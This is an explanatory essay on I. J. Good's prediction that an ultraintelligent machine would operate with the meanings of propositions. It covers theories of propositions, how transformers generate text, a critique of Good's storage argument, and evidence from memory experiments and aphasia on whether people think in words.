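# Whether advanced machine intelligence would reason with linguistic meaning and propositions

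## What it would mean for a machine to reason with propositions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine to far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity would have high linguistic ability and would operate with the meanings of propositions. He reasoned that working with meanings saves resources in people and would do so in machines.

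Computers can now write fluent English, but that doesn't settle whether they, or any more advanced successor, also work with the meanings of propositions. Answering that question draws on philosophy to explain what a proposition is, and on computer science to explain what happens inside a machine that produces sentences.

### Statements and propositions

Take four sentences:

- Anna sold the car to Ben.
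- Ben bought the car from Anna.
- It was Anna who sold Ben the car.
- Anna a vendu la voiture à Ben.

A statement is a particular string of words used to claim that something is so, and the list contains four of them. A proposition is what a statement expresses, and by the ordinary way of counting the list contains only one, that Anna sold Ben the car. All four statements are true if she sold it to him and false if she gave it to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*, truth belongs to the proposition in the first instance, and a sentence is true only because it expresses a true proposition. People can also believe the same proposition but put it in different words, as when a German speaker and an English speaker both believe that the earth is round.

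One statement can also express many propositions. "It's raining" expresses one proposition in Leeds on Monday and another in Lagos on Tuesday, and what "I ski" expresses depends on who is speaking. So a machine may need to know the time, place and speaker, as well as the words, to identify the proposition.

Philosophers disagree about what a proposition is. Good defined it as a class of logically equivalent statements. A related view identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. One problem is that "1+1=2" and "there is no greatest natural number" are both true in every possible world, so this view treats them as the same proposition and implies that anyone who believes the first also believes the second. Good's definition has the same problem with any two statements that are true by logic alone.

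The structured view avoids this by giving propositions parts. "Jason loves Patty" expresses something made up of Jason, the loving relation and Patty, in that arrangement, and the two truths about numbers differ because their parts differ. But under this finer definition, fewer sentences count as paraphrases of each other. If selling and buying are two relations, rather than one relation described in two ways, the first and second sentences about the car arguably express different propositions. This matters for Good's prediction because any saving from storing meanings depends on how many wordings share a meaning.

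Engel (1998), in *Propositions, sentences and statements*, says that propositions, on any definition, must be able to be true or false and must have compositional structure. These two features are enough for most purposes. Compositional structure means that the parts of a whole and their arrangement together determine its meaning. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but differ in meaning because the parts are arranged differently.

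Arrangement also distinguishes a proposition from a collection of concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside an AI system. From these concepts alone, we could not tell whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full proposition, we would still need to know whether the system believed it, had it as a goal, or was merely supposing it for the sake of argument.

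### Four claims about a machine

Good's prediction runs together several things that a machine might do:

1. It uses language. It takes in and produces sentences of a natural language, meaning one that people speak or write, such as English.
2. It stores knowledge by meaning. It keeps a fact in a form that does not depend on how anyone worded it.
3. It combines propositions by their structure. It builds new propositions from the parts of old ones, and draws conclusions from the way the parts fit together.
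4. It thinks in words. The steps between a question and its answer are themselves sentences of a natural language.

A chess program does none of these, though people often talk as if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalling a programmer's complaint that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program's memory meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from the rest of the computation. Dennett meant this as an objection to Jerry Fodor, the main modern defender of the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses internal, sentence-like representations that need not be in any spoken language. The reply, following Fodor, is that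 the program represents the board explicitly but never consults a rule about the queen, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect such a rule in memory.

One could argue that a board position in memory is already knowledge of a sort. Chalmers would allow that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and on that reading nearly every control device contains something like a proposition. Storing knowledge by meaning also requires a single record that many different wordings lead to, and a chess program receives no wordings.

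A phrasebook program might print the French for "Where is the station?" when a traveller types the question in English. The program uses language in a limited sense, since its input and output are both language. But it stores only particular wordings, so it can't translate "How do I get to the station?" unless that question has its own entry. Good expected dictionary look-up and some parsing to make mechanical translation partly successful, but thought that perfect translation would probably depend on meaning.

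Suppose a help-desk program files "I can't remember my password" and "How do I reset my login?" under the same number and sends both customers the same reply. Within its small domain, the program stores knowledge by meaning. But the number has no parts, so the program cannot combine two entries to infer something that neither contains.

A logic program can combine propositions by their structure. Given the formula sold(Anna, Ben, car), which means that Anna sold Ben the car, and the rule that whoever buys a thing then has it, the program derives has(Ben, car). Swapping the names produces a different proposition, from which the program derives that Anna has the car. With an add-on that translates between English and formulas, the program would use language, store information by meaning and combine it by structure, but none of its reasoning would be in English. Without the add-on, it would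 still combine propositions but use no natural language. The four claims therefore don't build on one another in a fixed order, and each needs its own evidence.

### Three tests

Storing by meaning and combining by structure are both hard to see from outside. Three tests help.

Paraphrase is the simplest test. A tester tells the system that Anna sold the car to Ben, then asks in other words, or in French, who bought it. If the system stores the fact by meaning, its answer should not change with the wording. The system must also distinguish statements that look alike but mean different things. "Ben sold the car to Anna" contains the same words as the original, so a program that scored similarity by shared words would rate it a perfect match and rate a French translation of the original far lower.

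Reasoning with propositions also means drawing consequences from them. Given that whales are mammals and Moby Dick is a whale, a machine should conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. A right answer proves little by itself, because the conclusion may have appeared in the machine's training text. Making the same inference on any subject would be stronger evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and Ben is late" can do the same with any other two facts joined by "and". Fodor and his colleague Zenon Pylyshyn explained this by a single mechanical operation that detaches one half of an "and" sentence, whatever that half is about. A tester can therefore check whether the machine still succeeds with invented names and unfamiliar facts.

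The last test is whether the machine can recombine the parts of propositions it understands to form new ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This ability extends to propositions that nobody has thought of before, and there is no limit to how long they can get. For example, Mary can give a test tube to John's daughter, to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. People soon lose track as the chain grows, but the usual explanation is that their memory and attention are limited, not that they don't understand how the parts combine. Similarly, a machine that fails on very long cases may still be able to recombine parts.

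Researchers can run all three tests by asking questions, and they can also look inside the machine for a state that the paraphrases share. Questions alone can mislead because, as Dennett's queen shows, behaviour can fit a proposition that the machine nowhere holds. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgments active at a given moment. In a neural network, he places standing beliefs in the weights, the numbers that training leaves behind, and active judgments in the activations, the numbers that arise while the network runs. A search inside the machine for a fact may have to cover both.

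### How a language model produces a word

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. One example is V4-Pro, the largest model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. In V4-Pro the list has 7,168 entries. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money.

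The vectors then pass through 61 layers, each with two main parts. The first is attention, which *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) compares to a database lookup. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It scores a token's query *q* against the key *k* of that token and of each earlier one, usually as exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of *q* and *k*. It then scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights to average the values. This lets the vector for "bank" pick up information from "river" a few words back. The second part, the feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to their input, so information from earlier layers can persist.

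After the last layer, the model turns the final vector *e* into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes this step as *p* = softmax(*We*), where the matrix *W* gives each token a score and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer 40-layer model that has a considerably different internal structure but still generates text this way.

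This procedure includes no propositions, so if a transformer has any, they must have formed in its weights and vectors during training. Reasoning could happen in two places under this procedure. A model can write text before its answer and read it back as it continues, which researchers call chain of thought, or it can reason at length in vectors without writing any tokens, which they call latent reasoning.

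### Four things a machine could save

Good's prediction rests on economy, and a saving has to be a saving of something. Four resources are in play.

Storage is the data the machine has to keep. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and while it runs it also keeps a cache of keys and values for the text it is processing. Computation is the arithmetic the machine performs, which engineers often count in operations per token. Storage and computation can decrease together. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache.

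Training data is the amount of text a machine learns from, which was 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. A machine that learned more from each example would need less of it, even if the machine were no smaller or faster. Communication is the amount of information the machine exchanges with anyone else, measured in tokens or bits. Good was also thinking of communication when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor.

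Using less of one resource often means using more of another. When many requests to a DeepSeek model begin with the same text, the company can store certain intermediate results for that text on disk, which takes a lot of space. It can also store none of them and recompute them for each request, or store some at intervals and recompute the rest. Similarly, a machine that reduced every incoming sentence to its proposition might need less space to store facts, but it would have to do extra computation each time a sentence arrived.

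## I. J. Good's argument that meaning saves storage

Good's paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, one of which he published as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating all of a man's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars. The machine's designers would therefore want large savings, and he thought the brain already made one by storing the meaning of statements instead of their wording.

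### Why the machine would need ordinary language

Some of Good's reasons for expecting the machine to use language have nothing to do with storage. The machine would learn from its instructor and later teach him, and it would have to translate and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. Good also thought it very possible, without saying why, that natural languages, or something closer to them than to formal logic, are an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

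Good had written in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed English if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation became possible. That would take a deep analysis of meaning, because the problems involve reasoning by analogy, which the programming languages of the time barely handled.

Most of these are reasons for a machine to use language with people, which it could do by translating between English and a quite different internal code. Only the remark about imagination concerns the machine's own thinking. In 1962 Good expected machines to communicate with each other without spoken English, avoiding "the slow medium of speech". He turned to the theory of communication to show that designers must also attend to meaning inside the machine.

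### From sounds to words to meanings

Suppose a cable carries square electrical pulses, which noise distorts as they travel. A device on the cable can identify a distorted signal as a pulse and send on a fresh square one. Engineers call this regeneration, and Good extends the word to any process that replaces a noisy or variable signal with the standard item it stands for. Regeneration works only if the possible signals start far enough apart that their received versions still fall into separate clumps, so the receiver can tell which clump a signal belongs to.

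Spoken words work the same way. No two people pronounce "car" exactly alike, and Good describes a word as a clump of similar sounds. The listener replaces the sound with the word, which saves both storage and computation. The listener can also remember anything else of interest, such as a hoarse voice. Regeneration happens to some extent with single speech sounds, words and sentences. Good treats the step from a sentence to its meaning as the last stage of the same process, so for him understanding "Ben bought the car from Anna" is the same sort of act as recognising a pulse.

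Each definite decision throws information away, and a wrong one can spoil everything that comes after it. Suppose someone half hears "She paid with a fif– pound note". A listener who settles at once on "fifteen" won't be able to make sense of the sentence, because there are no fifteen-pound notes. The listener would do better to keep both possibilities, say at 0.6 for "fifteen" and 0.4 for "fifty", until the rest of the sentence rules one out.

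Good calls this probabilistic regeneration. It takes more work to handle than a definite decision about each sound, but less than carrying the whole sound forward. He is certain that a machine that recognises ordinary speech would need it, because deciding on every sound in turn would work only for people who spoke "with priggish accuracy". He illustrates how much expectations matter with a well-known trick for selling speech synthesisers, in which the seller tells the audience in advance what the machine will say so that they hear it clearly.

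Meanings can be uncertain in the same way. "Anna left Ben the car" could mean that she died and he inherited it, or that she took the bus and he could drive. A machine could store both propositions with a probability for each and wait for more evidence. A perfectly rational listener would do this for every possible interpretation, but the calculation itself takes effort, and Good thought that a compromise between definite decisions and probabilities would usually be best. He also didn't expect memories to be stored as compactly as possible. They keep some redundancy so that errors can be detected, and gradually lose it as they age.

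### What the machine could store as a meaning

To store a proposition, a machine needs something physical that stands for it. One candidate is the class of all equivalent statements, much as some logicians define the number three as the class of all trios. The machine would need information only about which rewordings preserve meaning, not about the outside world. Good therefore thought this approach might suit a reasoning machine with few senses or limbs.

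But the class would be far too unwieldy to use. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) describe a tool they built for annotators to record the correct translations of a sentence. They found that naturally occurring sentences have billions of correct translations.

Equivalence between real statements also tends to fail over a chain of rewordings. In the sequence "The soup is scalding", "The soup is very hot", "The soup is hot" and "The soup is quite warm", a listener might accept each statement as a rewording of the one before, but nobody would accept the last as a rewording of the first. Good conceded that strictly transitive rewordings, which would remain equivalent throughout such a chain, are rare in languages.

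Logicians can get strict equivalence by inventing a small language. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. The community has 64 possible complete descriptions. "*a* is a young man and *b* is a young woman" is true in four of them, because *c* could be any of four kinds of person. Any statement true in the same four descriptions has the same meaning, so the list of four could serve as the stored meaning.

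This gives the census language a canonical form, one standard expression that replaces all statements of the same proposition. But the number of complete descriptions is 2 raised to the product of the number of people and the number of properties. For a hundred people and ten properties, that number has 302 digits.

Logical equivalence also merges statements that most people would keep apart. By the measures of Carnap and Bar-Hillel, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, because they assume an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. They accept that, in another sense, a real person could learn quite a lot from the sentence. A real machine, like a real person, doesn't already know all of logic and mathematics. If it filed logically equivalent statements as one, it would have to recognise every truth of arithmetic however it was written, which can be as hard as proving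 a theorem.

Good thought that a canonical form for ordinary statements would clearly improve on storing the whole class, and would largely solve the problem of translating technical literature perfectly. He also thought the language it required would be extremely difficult to design, and perhaps logically impossible. Designing it might take an ultraintelligent machine, in which case the language could not be used to build the first one.

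Behaviourists offer another definition of a statement's meaning, which is its effects on what people do. In support, Good cites a finding by the researcher Jacobson that thinking of a movement produces electrical activity in the muscles that would carry it out. He considered the approach useful for educating a robot. It is much less useful to the robot's designer, who has to decide what goes on inside it.

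### How a neural net might hold meanings and learn them

That left the internal states of an artificial neural net, which Good approached through the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a very large group of neurons that stay active together for about half a second and damp down activity in the rest of the cortex, so that only one assembly dominates at a time. A word or familiar phrase often has its own assembly, and a ten-second sentence activates about twenty in sequence. Good guessed that each assembly uses about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, which means that every neuron must belong to a great many assemblies.

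Good added an emphasis on subassemblies. When an assembly breaks up, these smaller groups of neurons stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds, and help to determine which assembly comes next. In his theory, the meaning of a statement is physically the set of subassemblies it leaves active. Two statements are close in meaning if they leave similar sets active, or different sets with similar effects, so meaning comes in degrees. Good compares this to recognising a cow, which requires enough of a cow's properties but perhaps no particular one.

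The designers of a canonical language would have to solve every problem of semantics, the study of meaning, before they built anything, but the designers of a neural net might not. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good had pointed out that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. The net would then learn semantics much as a child does, by positive and negative reinforcement. A connection would have a small chance of getting stronger whenever it helped to activate or inhibit an artificial neuron, and a small chance of getting weaker whenever it went unused for a while. In 1962 Good planned to begin with demonstrations and rewards, as with a baby, and go on to conversation and rewards. In 1959 he had suggested that the machine might also reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences.

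Good thought that rewards could produce more than habits of word association. He pointed out that people can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never met the two words together, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare". He supposed that an active assembly slightly activates all the assemblies closely associated with it. If those for buses, ferries and the like are often slightly activated together, they may in time form a new assembly that represents the whole group, perhaps with the word "vehicle" attached. The net can then apply what it has learned about buses to ferries, so it needs less training data. Good called making sure that this would happen one of the most vital problems of design, and he didn't claim to have solved it.

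All of this was speculation, and Good said that experiments might disprove it. Current language models support his general approach, since nobody had to design a canonical language for them. They got their weights from training, although mostly by predicting text rather than from a teacher's rewards. This doesn't settle whether statements with the same meaning end up sharing a state inside the models.

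### A formula for the meaning of a statement

Good also proposed a way to put numbers on meaning. Let *S* be a statement, *A* a possible next thought (strictly, the next assembly to become dominant), *H* the sequence of thoughts just before it, and *G* the person's general frame of mind. His formula 7.1 is then

log [ P(*A* | *H*, *G*, told *S*) / P(*A* | *H*, *G*, told that *S* is false) ]

It assumes that the person has no reason to doubt the informant. Suppose a driver hears that the bridge is closed. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

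| Next thought | Told "The bridge is closed" | Told that this is false | Formula 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the ferry | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Driving across | 0.02 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Having lunch | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The thought of the ferry is ten times as likely after the statement as after its negation, so the value is 1, the base-10 logarithm of ten. For the negation, the two probabilities swap, so the value is −1. The statement's meaning is the full set of these values, for every possible next thought after every sequence of thoughts and in every frame of mind.

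Formula 7.2 replaces the denominator in formula 7.1 with the probability of *A* when the driver has heard nothing either way. Good uses it to measure the "effectiveness" of a statement, which depends on what the driver already believed. If a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge is closed, and her thoughts before she hears anything are a mixture in that proportion, her probability of thinking of the ferry is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.057. Formula 7.2 then gives log(0.30/0.057), or about 0.72. For a driver who is already 90% sure of the closure, the starting probability is 0.273 and the result is about 0.04. The second driver learns less from the statement, but it means the same to both. Formula 7.1 gives 1 in both cases because neither of its probabilities describes a driver who has heard nothing.

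Formula 7.1 measures the difference that the truth of a statement makes, so it can miss part of what the statement is about. "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge isn't closed" both make people think of the bridge, and if they do so equally, the formula gives that thought a value of zero. The formula also picks up private associations, such as those of a driver who once nearly drowned on a ferry. Good accepted this because he wanted the meaning that a statement has for a particular man or machine. For a more public meaning, he suggested using many subjects, or only literal-minded ones.

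Nobody could measure these probabilities in a brain, but a language model provides probabilities for text. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) describes a related method that represents a sentence by the distribution of its possible continuations. Two sentences are similar in meaning to the extent that a model would continue them in the same ways. There are too many continuations to check them all, so in practice the comparison uses only a selection. The method uses text where Good used thoughts, and it omits his comparison of a statement with its denial.

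Formula 7.1 is in some tension with the definition of a proposition as a class of logically equivalent statements. "17 × 19 = 323" and "1 + 1 = 2" are logically equivalent, yet they lead to different thoughts, so the formula gives them different meanings, which seems right. But the storage argument needs many statements to have exactly the same meaning, and by this standard very few would, because ordinary paraphrases also tend to lead to slightly different thoughts.

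### The storage calculation

Good supposes that people can express each proposition in 100 different statements, and that each statement has an entirely distinct representation in the brain. Let *N* be the number of ordered pairs of propositions that a person associates, such as "The bridge is closed" with "The ferry will be crowded". Any of the 100 statements of the first proposition could occur alongside any of the 100 statements of the second. A brain that stored statements would therefore need 10,000*N* associations, compared with *N* for a brain that stored propositions. The brain that stored statements would also need 100 times as many records for the propositions themselves.

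Good considered the associations more important than the records. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers of his day could already store that many with little difficulty. Recall was the hard part, and a person usually has to have several other facts in mind to recall one.

But a machine that stores propositions still has to get from an incoming statement to the right proposition, and Good leaves out the cost of doing so. The following correction is an addition to his paper and not part of it. Suppose that the machine keeps one link from every wording to its proposition, and that all links cost the same. With *k* wordings for each of *M* propositions, it needs *kM* of these links as well as the *N* associations. The number of links therefore falls by a factor of

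*k*²*N* / (*N* + *kM*)

For a million propositions and ten million associations, the formula gives these results:

| Wordings per proposition | Links between statements | Links using propositions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 11 million | 0.9 times (a loss) |
| 2 | 40 million | 12 million | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 1 billion | 20 million | 50 times |
| 100 | 100 billion | 110 million | about 900 times |

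With 100 wordings, the saving is therefore a factor of about 900, which is still very large but well short of 10,000. Of the 110 million remaining links, 100 million only connect wordings to propositions. The saving would approach 10,000 only if each proposition had many more than 100 associations, and in this example each has ten.

The machine in this calculation also keeps a record of all 100 million wordings, so it loses the hundredfold saving on the propositions. It could recover that saving by using a dictionary and a grammar to work out the proposition from the words each time, but this would take more computation.

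Another problem with the comparison is that a hundred wordings for each of a million propositions makes 100 million statements, ten times what Good thought anyone could learn in a lifetime. Nobody would store 10,000*N* associations, because nobody meets most of those wordings, let alone most of the pairs. A person who stored only statements would instead miss many associations. She might learn that the ferry gets crowded when the bridge is closed, and then fail to think of it when told that the bridge was shut. Storing meanings would arguably save her training data more than storage, since she could learn an association once and have it in every wording.

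### How many statements share a proposition

The estimated saving depends heavily on the number of wordings per proposition, and Good called his figure of 100 a pure guess. If all correct translations of a sentence have the same meaning, the billions that Dreyer and Marcu report would make 100 much too low. A strict judge would count fewer, because acceptable translations can differ in emphasis or tone. With only two strict equivalents per proposition, the saving drops to a factor of about three, and with one it becomes a small loss.

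The theory of regeneration has the same problem. It requires signals that fall into well-separated clumps, as words mostly do, since people couldn't otherwise follow each other's speech. But the statements about the soup shade into one another. A machine that stored them all as one proposition could no longer distinguish soup that is pleasant to eat from soup that burns the mouth, and storing each statement separately would save no space.

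Good could reply that sets of subassemblies can overlap. Two near-synonyms could share most of their representation and differ in the rest, which would take less storage than two separate records. This seems a sensible way to store shades of meaning. But then no single item in the machine would be the proposition, and the factor of 10,000 depends on there being exactly one.

Information theorists have since made the economy argument more formal. The entropy of a source is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for each message. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) groups messages with the same meaning into sets and defines semantic entropy as the entropy of those sets instead of the individual messages. According to *Semantic Huffman Coding using Synonymous Mapping* (2024), semantic entropy is never more than ordinary entropy, and it sets the lower limit on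 the average length of a code that has to convey only the meaning.

The saving by this measure is modest. This report's calculation assumes a million equally likely propositions and, following Good's guess, 100 equally likely wordings of each. A statement then takes about 26.6 bits to specify and a proposition 19.9, so dropping the wording saves 6.6 bits, or a quarter of the message. Good gets a hundredfold saving because he counts each wording as a separate record, but an efficient code needs only a few extra bits to indicate which wording someone used. The definition also assumes that the sets of synonyms are already known, and identifying them is the difficult part for natural language.

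### Wordings share their parts

Real statements don't have entirely distinct representations, because they share words. Suppose a sentence has ten places, and a speaker can fill each in eight ways without changing the meaning. That allows just over a billion wordings, but a machine could cover them all by storing 80 phrases and the order of the places. Dreyer and Marcu's tool likewise encodes huge numbers of translations compactly. Good assumed entirely distinct representations only for the sake of argument. The assumption fits badly with his own theory, in which each neuron takes part in a great many assemblies, and statements that share words would presumably share subassemblies.

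Associations can share parts too. One link between the words "bridge" and "ferry" would connect thousands of pairs of statements about bridges and ferries without using propositions. The document-retrieval systems that Good discusses work roughly like this, matching documents to index terms that a library customer lists. A machine that stored facts this way would need much less storage than the one he argues against, so storing propositions would save far less by comparison.

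A machine that stored only links between words would also make mistakes. It couldn't distinguish "Anna sold the car to Ben" from "Ben sold the car to Anna", and it would connect the ferry to an open bridge as readily as to a closed one. To get these right, it would have to store more than which words go together. So accuracy is at least as strong a reason for storing meanings as saving space is.

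### What kind of code the argument favours

The machine could simply number its propositions. Twenty binary digits are enough to give each of a million propositions its own number. All the statements that express a proposition would lead to the same number, just as the help desk files two differently worded questions under one number. Associations would then link the numbers, and the machine would make every saving in the table above.

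The storage argument therefore supports the claim that an advanced machine would store knowledge by meaning. It does not support the claims that the machine would combine propositions by their structure or think in words, because the numbers have no internal structure and belong to no language. Good concludes that the machine will be able to operate with the meanings of propositions. If that includes drawing conclusions from them, his claim goes further than the calculation supports.

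Giving propositions parts would also save storage, although Good doesn't make this argument. With 1,000 people and 100 relations, such as liking or employing, one can form 100 million simple propositions about who stands in which relation to whom. Numbering every proposition would take 100 million entries, while numbering the people and relations separately would take 1,100, plus a rule for combining them. Good had considered one sentence-like code, the canonical language, but thought it might be impossible to design. He preferred a code in which each meaning is a pattern of active neurons, and he left out syntax for simplicity when he worked out how one pattern calls up another.

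## What human thought suggests

Good based his prediction about machines on the assumption that people remember the meaning of a statement and forget its wording. Experiments soon after his paper largely support this assumption. It is much more doubtful that people think in a natural language, and a good deal of the evidence on that question comes from people who have lost the ability to use language.

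### Memory for meaning and memory for wording

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs published an experiment in which she played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. She followed each passage with one test sentence, and the listeners had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or had been changed.

One passage contained "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." Some listeners then heard this sentence repeated exactly. Others heard a version with the same meaning, either "He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it" or a sentence in the passive. Others heard "Galileo, the great Italian scientist, sent him a letter about it", which uses nearly the same words to report a different event.

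When the test came straight after the original, people usually noticed every kind of change. After 80 more syllables of the passage, which take less than half a minute to say, they were close to guessing whether the form had changed, but they still noticed changes of meaning after 160 syllables.

The listeners noticed the change that made Galileo the writer of the letter, which they couldn't have done if they had remembered only a list of words. They missed the switch to the passive, which they would have caught if they had remembered the whole English sentence. They seem to have kept the proposition, and the wording only long enough to work out what it meant. People can remember exact wording when they need to, as actors do, but it usually takes deliberate effort.

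In 1971 John Bransford and Jeffery Franks found that people merge propositions in memory. Listeners heard sentences such as "The ants were in the kitchen" and "The ants ate the sweet jelly", each containing one to three of the four ideas that made up a scene. Afterwards they couldn't tell the sentences they had heard from new combinations of the same ideas. They were most confident of having heard the sentence that contained all four ideas, although they had never heard it. But they did reject sentences that mixed ideas from different scenes.

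Good's storage calculation gave each proposition its own record and then linked the records. These listeners seem to have built a single record of the whole scene, which saves more storage but doesn't preserve what anyone said. That suits a person who wants to know what happened to the jelly, but it would be a serious fault in a court witness or a machine that has to quote its sources. Psychologists later disputed how to score the answers, and the effect shrinks when people remember more of the specific sentences.

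### Reasoning after the loss of grammar

A person who stores meanings could still put them back into English to think. *Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought* (Kompa, 2023) traces the question of whether people think in natural language back to Plato, who described thinking as the soul's conversation with itself and seems to have meant a conversation in natural language. Augustine thought the language was mental. The New York Times (2024) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that a severe deficit of language will bring a severe deficit of thought.

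Aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage such as a stroke, offers a test of that view. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) examined three men with severe aphasia. The men could still match most single words to pictures, but they had lost their grammar. The sentence "The lion killed the man" did not help them choose between a picture of a man killing a lion and one of a lion killing a man. They scored between 32 and 49 on 100 such sentences, where guessing would give about 50.

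Order also matters in subtraction, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. The three men got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such problems right. They also solved between 43 and 52 of 64 problems with brackets, and very few of their mistakes came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. One man, asked to keep making a number bigger without reaching the next whole number, went from 2.9 to 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding decimal places.

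They weren't simply saying the sums to themselves in words. One of them matched spoken number words between 20 and 100 to the right numerals less than half the time, yet got 19 out of 20 additions right when the problems were written in numerals.

This is strong evidence that adults can combine symbols by their structure without the grammar of a natural language, but not that they could have learned to do so without language. All three men learned arithmetic long before they lost their language, and one had been a university professor who knew advanced mathematics. Varley and colleagues allow that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics. The men could also still use numerals, which are themselves a system of symbols.

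Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, tested another patient, PH, who could no longer handle the kind of clause that English uses to report a belief, as in "Anna thinks that the shop is open". He was still almost perfect at working out that someone held a false belief.

### The brain-imaging case and its critics

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) draws on brain scans of healthy people as well as the evidence from patients. Researchers first find each person's language network, the areas that respond more to language than to a similar control, such as strings of made-up words. The same areas respond whether people listen, read, speak or write. They show little or no response when people do mathematics, follow a formal argument, read computer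 code or think about someone else's state of mind.

The separation also holds in the other direction, since some people with brain damage speak normally but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from ambiguity. "Anna left Ben the car" has two meanings, but a person who thinks it normally knows which one she has in mind. If her thought were just the English sentence, it would be equally ambiguous. Ambiguity makes sense in a tool for communication, because it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows.

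The language network is active during some nonverbal tasks. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova et al., 2021) found that pictures of events activate the network in healthy people, though less than sentences about the same events. The paper also tested two of the men from the arithmetic study, whose strokes had damaged most of the network. They understood the pictured events about as well as healthy people did. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that a person could do without it.

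The same point weakens one of the more direct challenges to the imaging case. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 native users of Japanese Sign Language as they solved puzzles made only of pictures. Several language areas were more active when participants chose the missing scene in a story than when they chose the missing piece of a picture. But this doesn't show that they needed language to follow the story. The researchers also decided in advance that picture stories call for "propositional" and "clausal" processing and counted both as linguistic, a classification that a defender of non-linguistic thought could reject while accepting the scan results.

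Other critics include Forkel and Hagoort (2024), who stress in *Redefining language networks* that language depends on interactions across widespread parts of the brain, which makes it harder to say that a task doesn't involve language. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them. He argues from aesthetics and from Chomsky's theory of grammar, but neither explains how a man who can't interpret "The lion killed the man" can still work out a sum with nested brackets.

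In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) give the most useful reply. They accept that the brain's language and reasoning networks are separate but deny that this makes them independent. Hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss, even though nobody thinks seeing is a linguistic process. Language might similarly shape reasoning that happens elsewhere in the brain. They conclude that words help people form useful internal models of the world, not that people think in words.

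### Where words help

Some patients with aphasia do lose more than language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia to 23 without it. When asked to arrange pictures into a story, the patients with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. The difference remained significant after correcting for the size of the brain injury, which was on average over four times as large in the patients with aphasia.

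They conclude that language supports reasoning in particular, because the groups did not differ significantly at spotting what was missing from a picture. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the patients with aphasia scored 49% on the missing-part task and the others 69%, which is also a large gap. More of the patients with aphasia fell into the impaired range on that task than on the story task. In a second study, of 81 patients, those with aphasia worked out an average of 2.6 of the 6 hidden rules in a card-sorting game, against 4.4 for those without. Patients who had trouble understanding speech showed the clearest deficits, but the two worst-affected groups had only seven people between them.

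These averages are consistent with the findings on the three men who could calculate. One person who reasons well without grammar is enough to show that reasoning doesn't require grammar. An average over many patients can show that language helps reasoning, or that large strokes tend to damage both.

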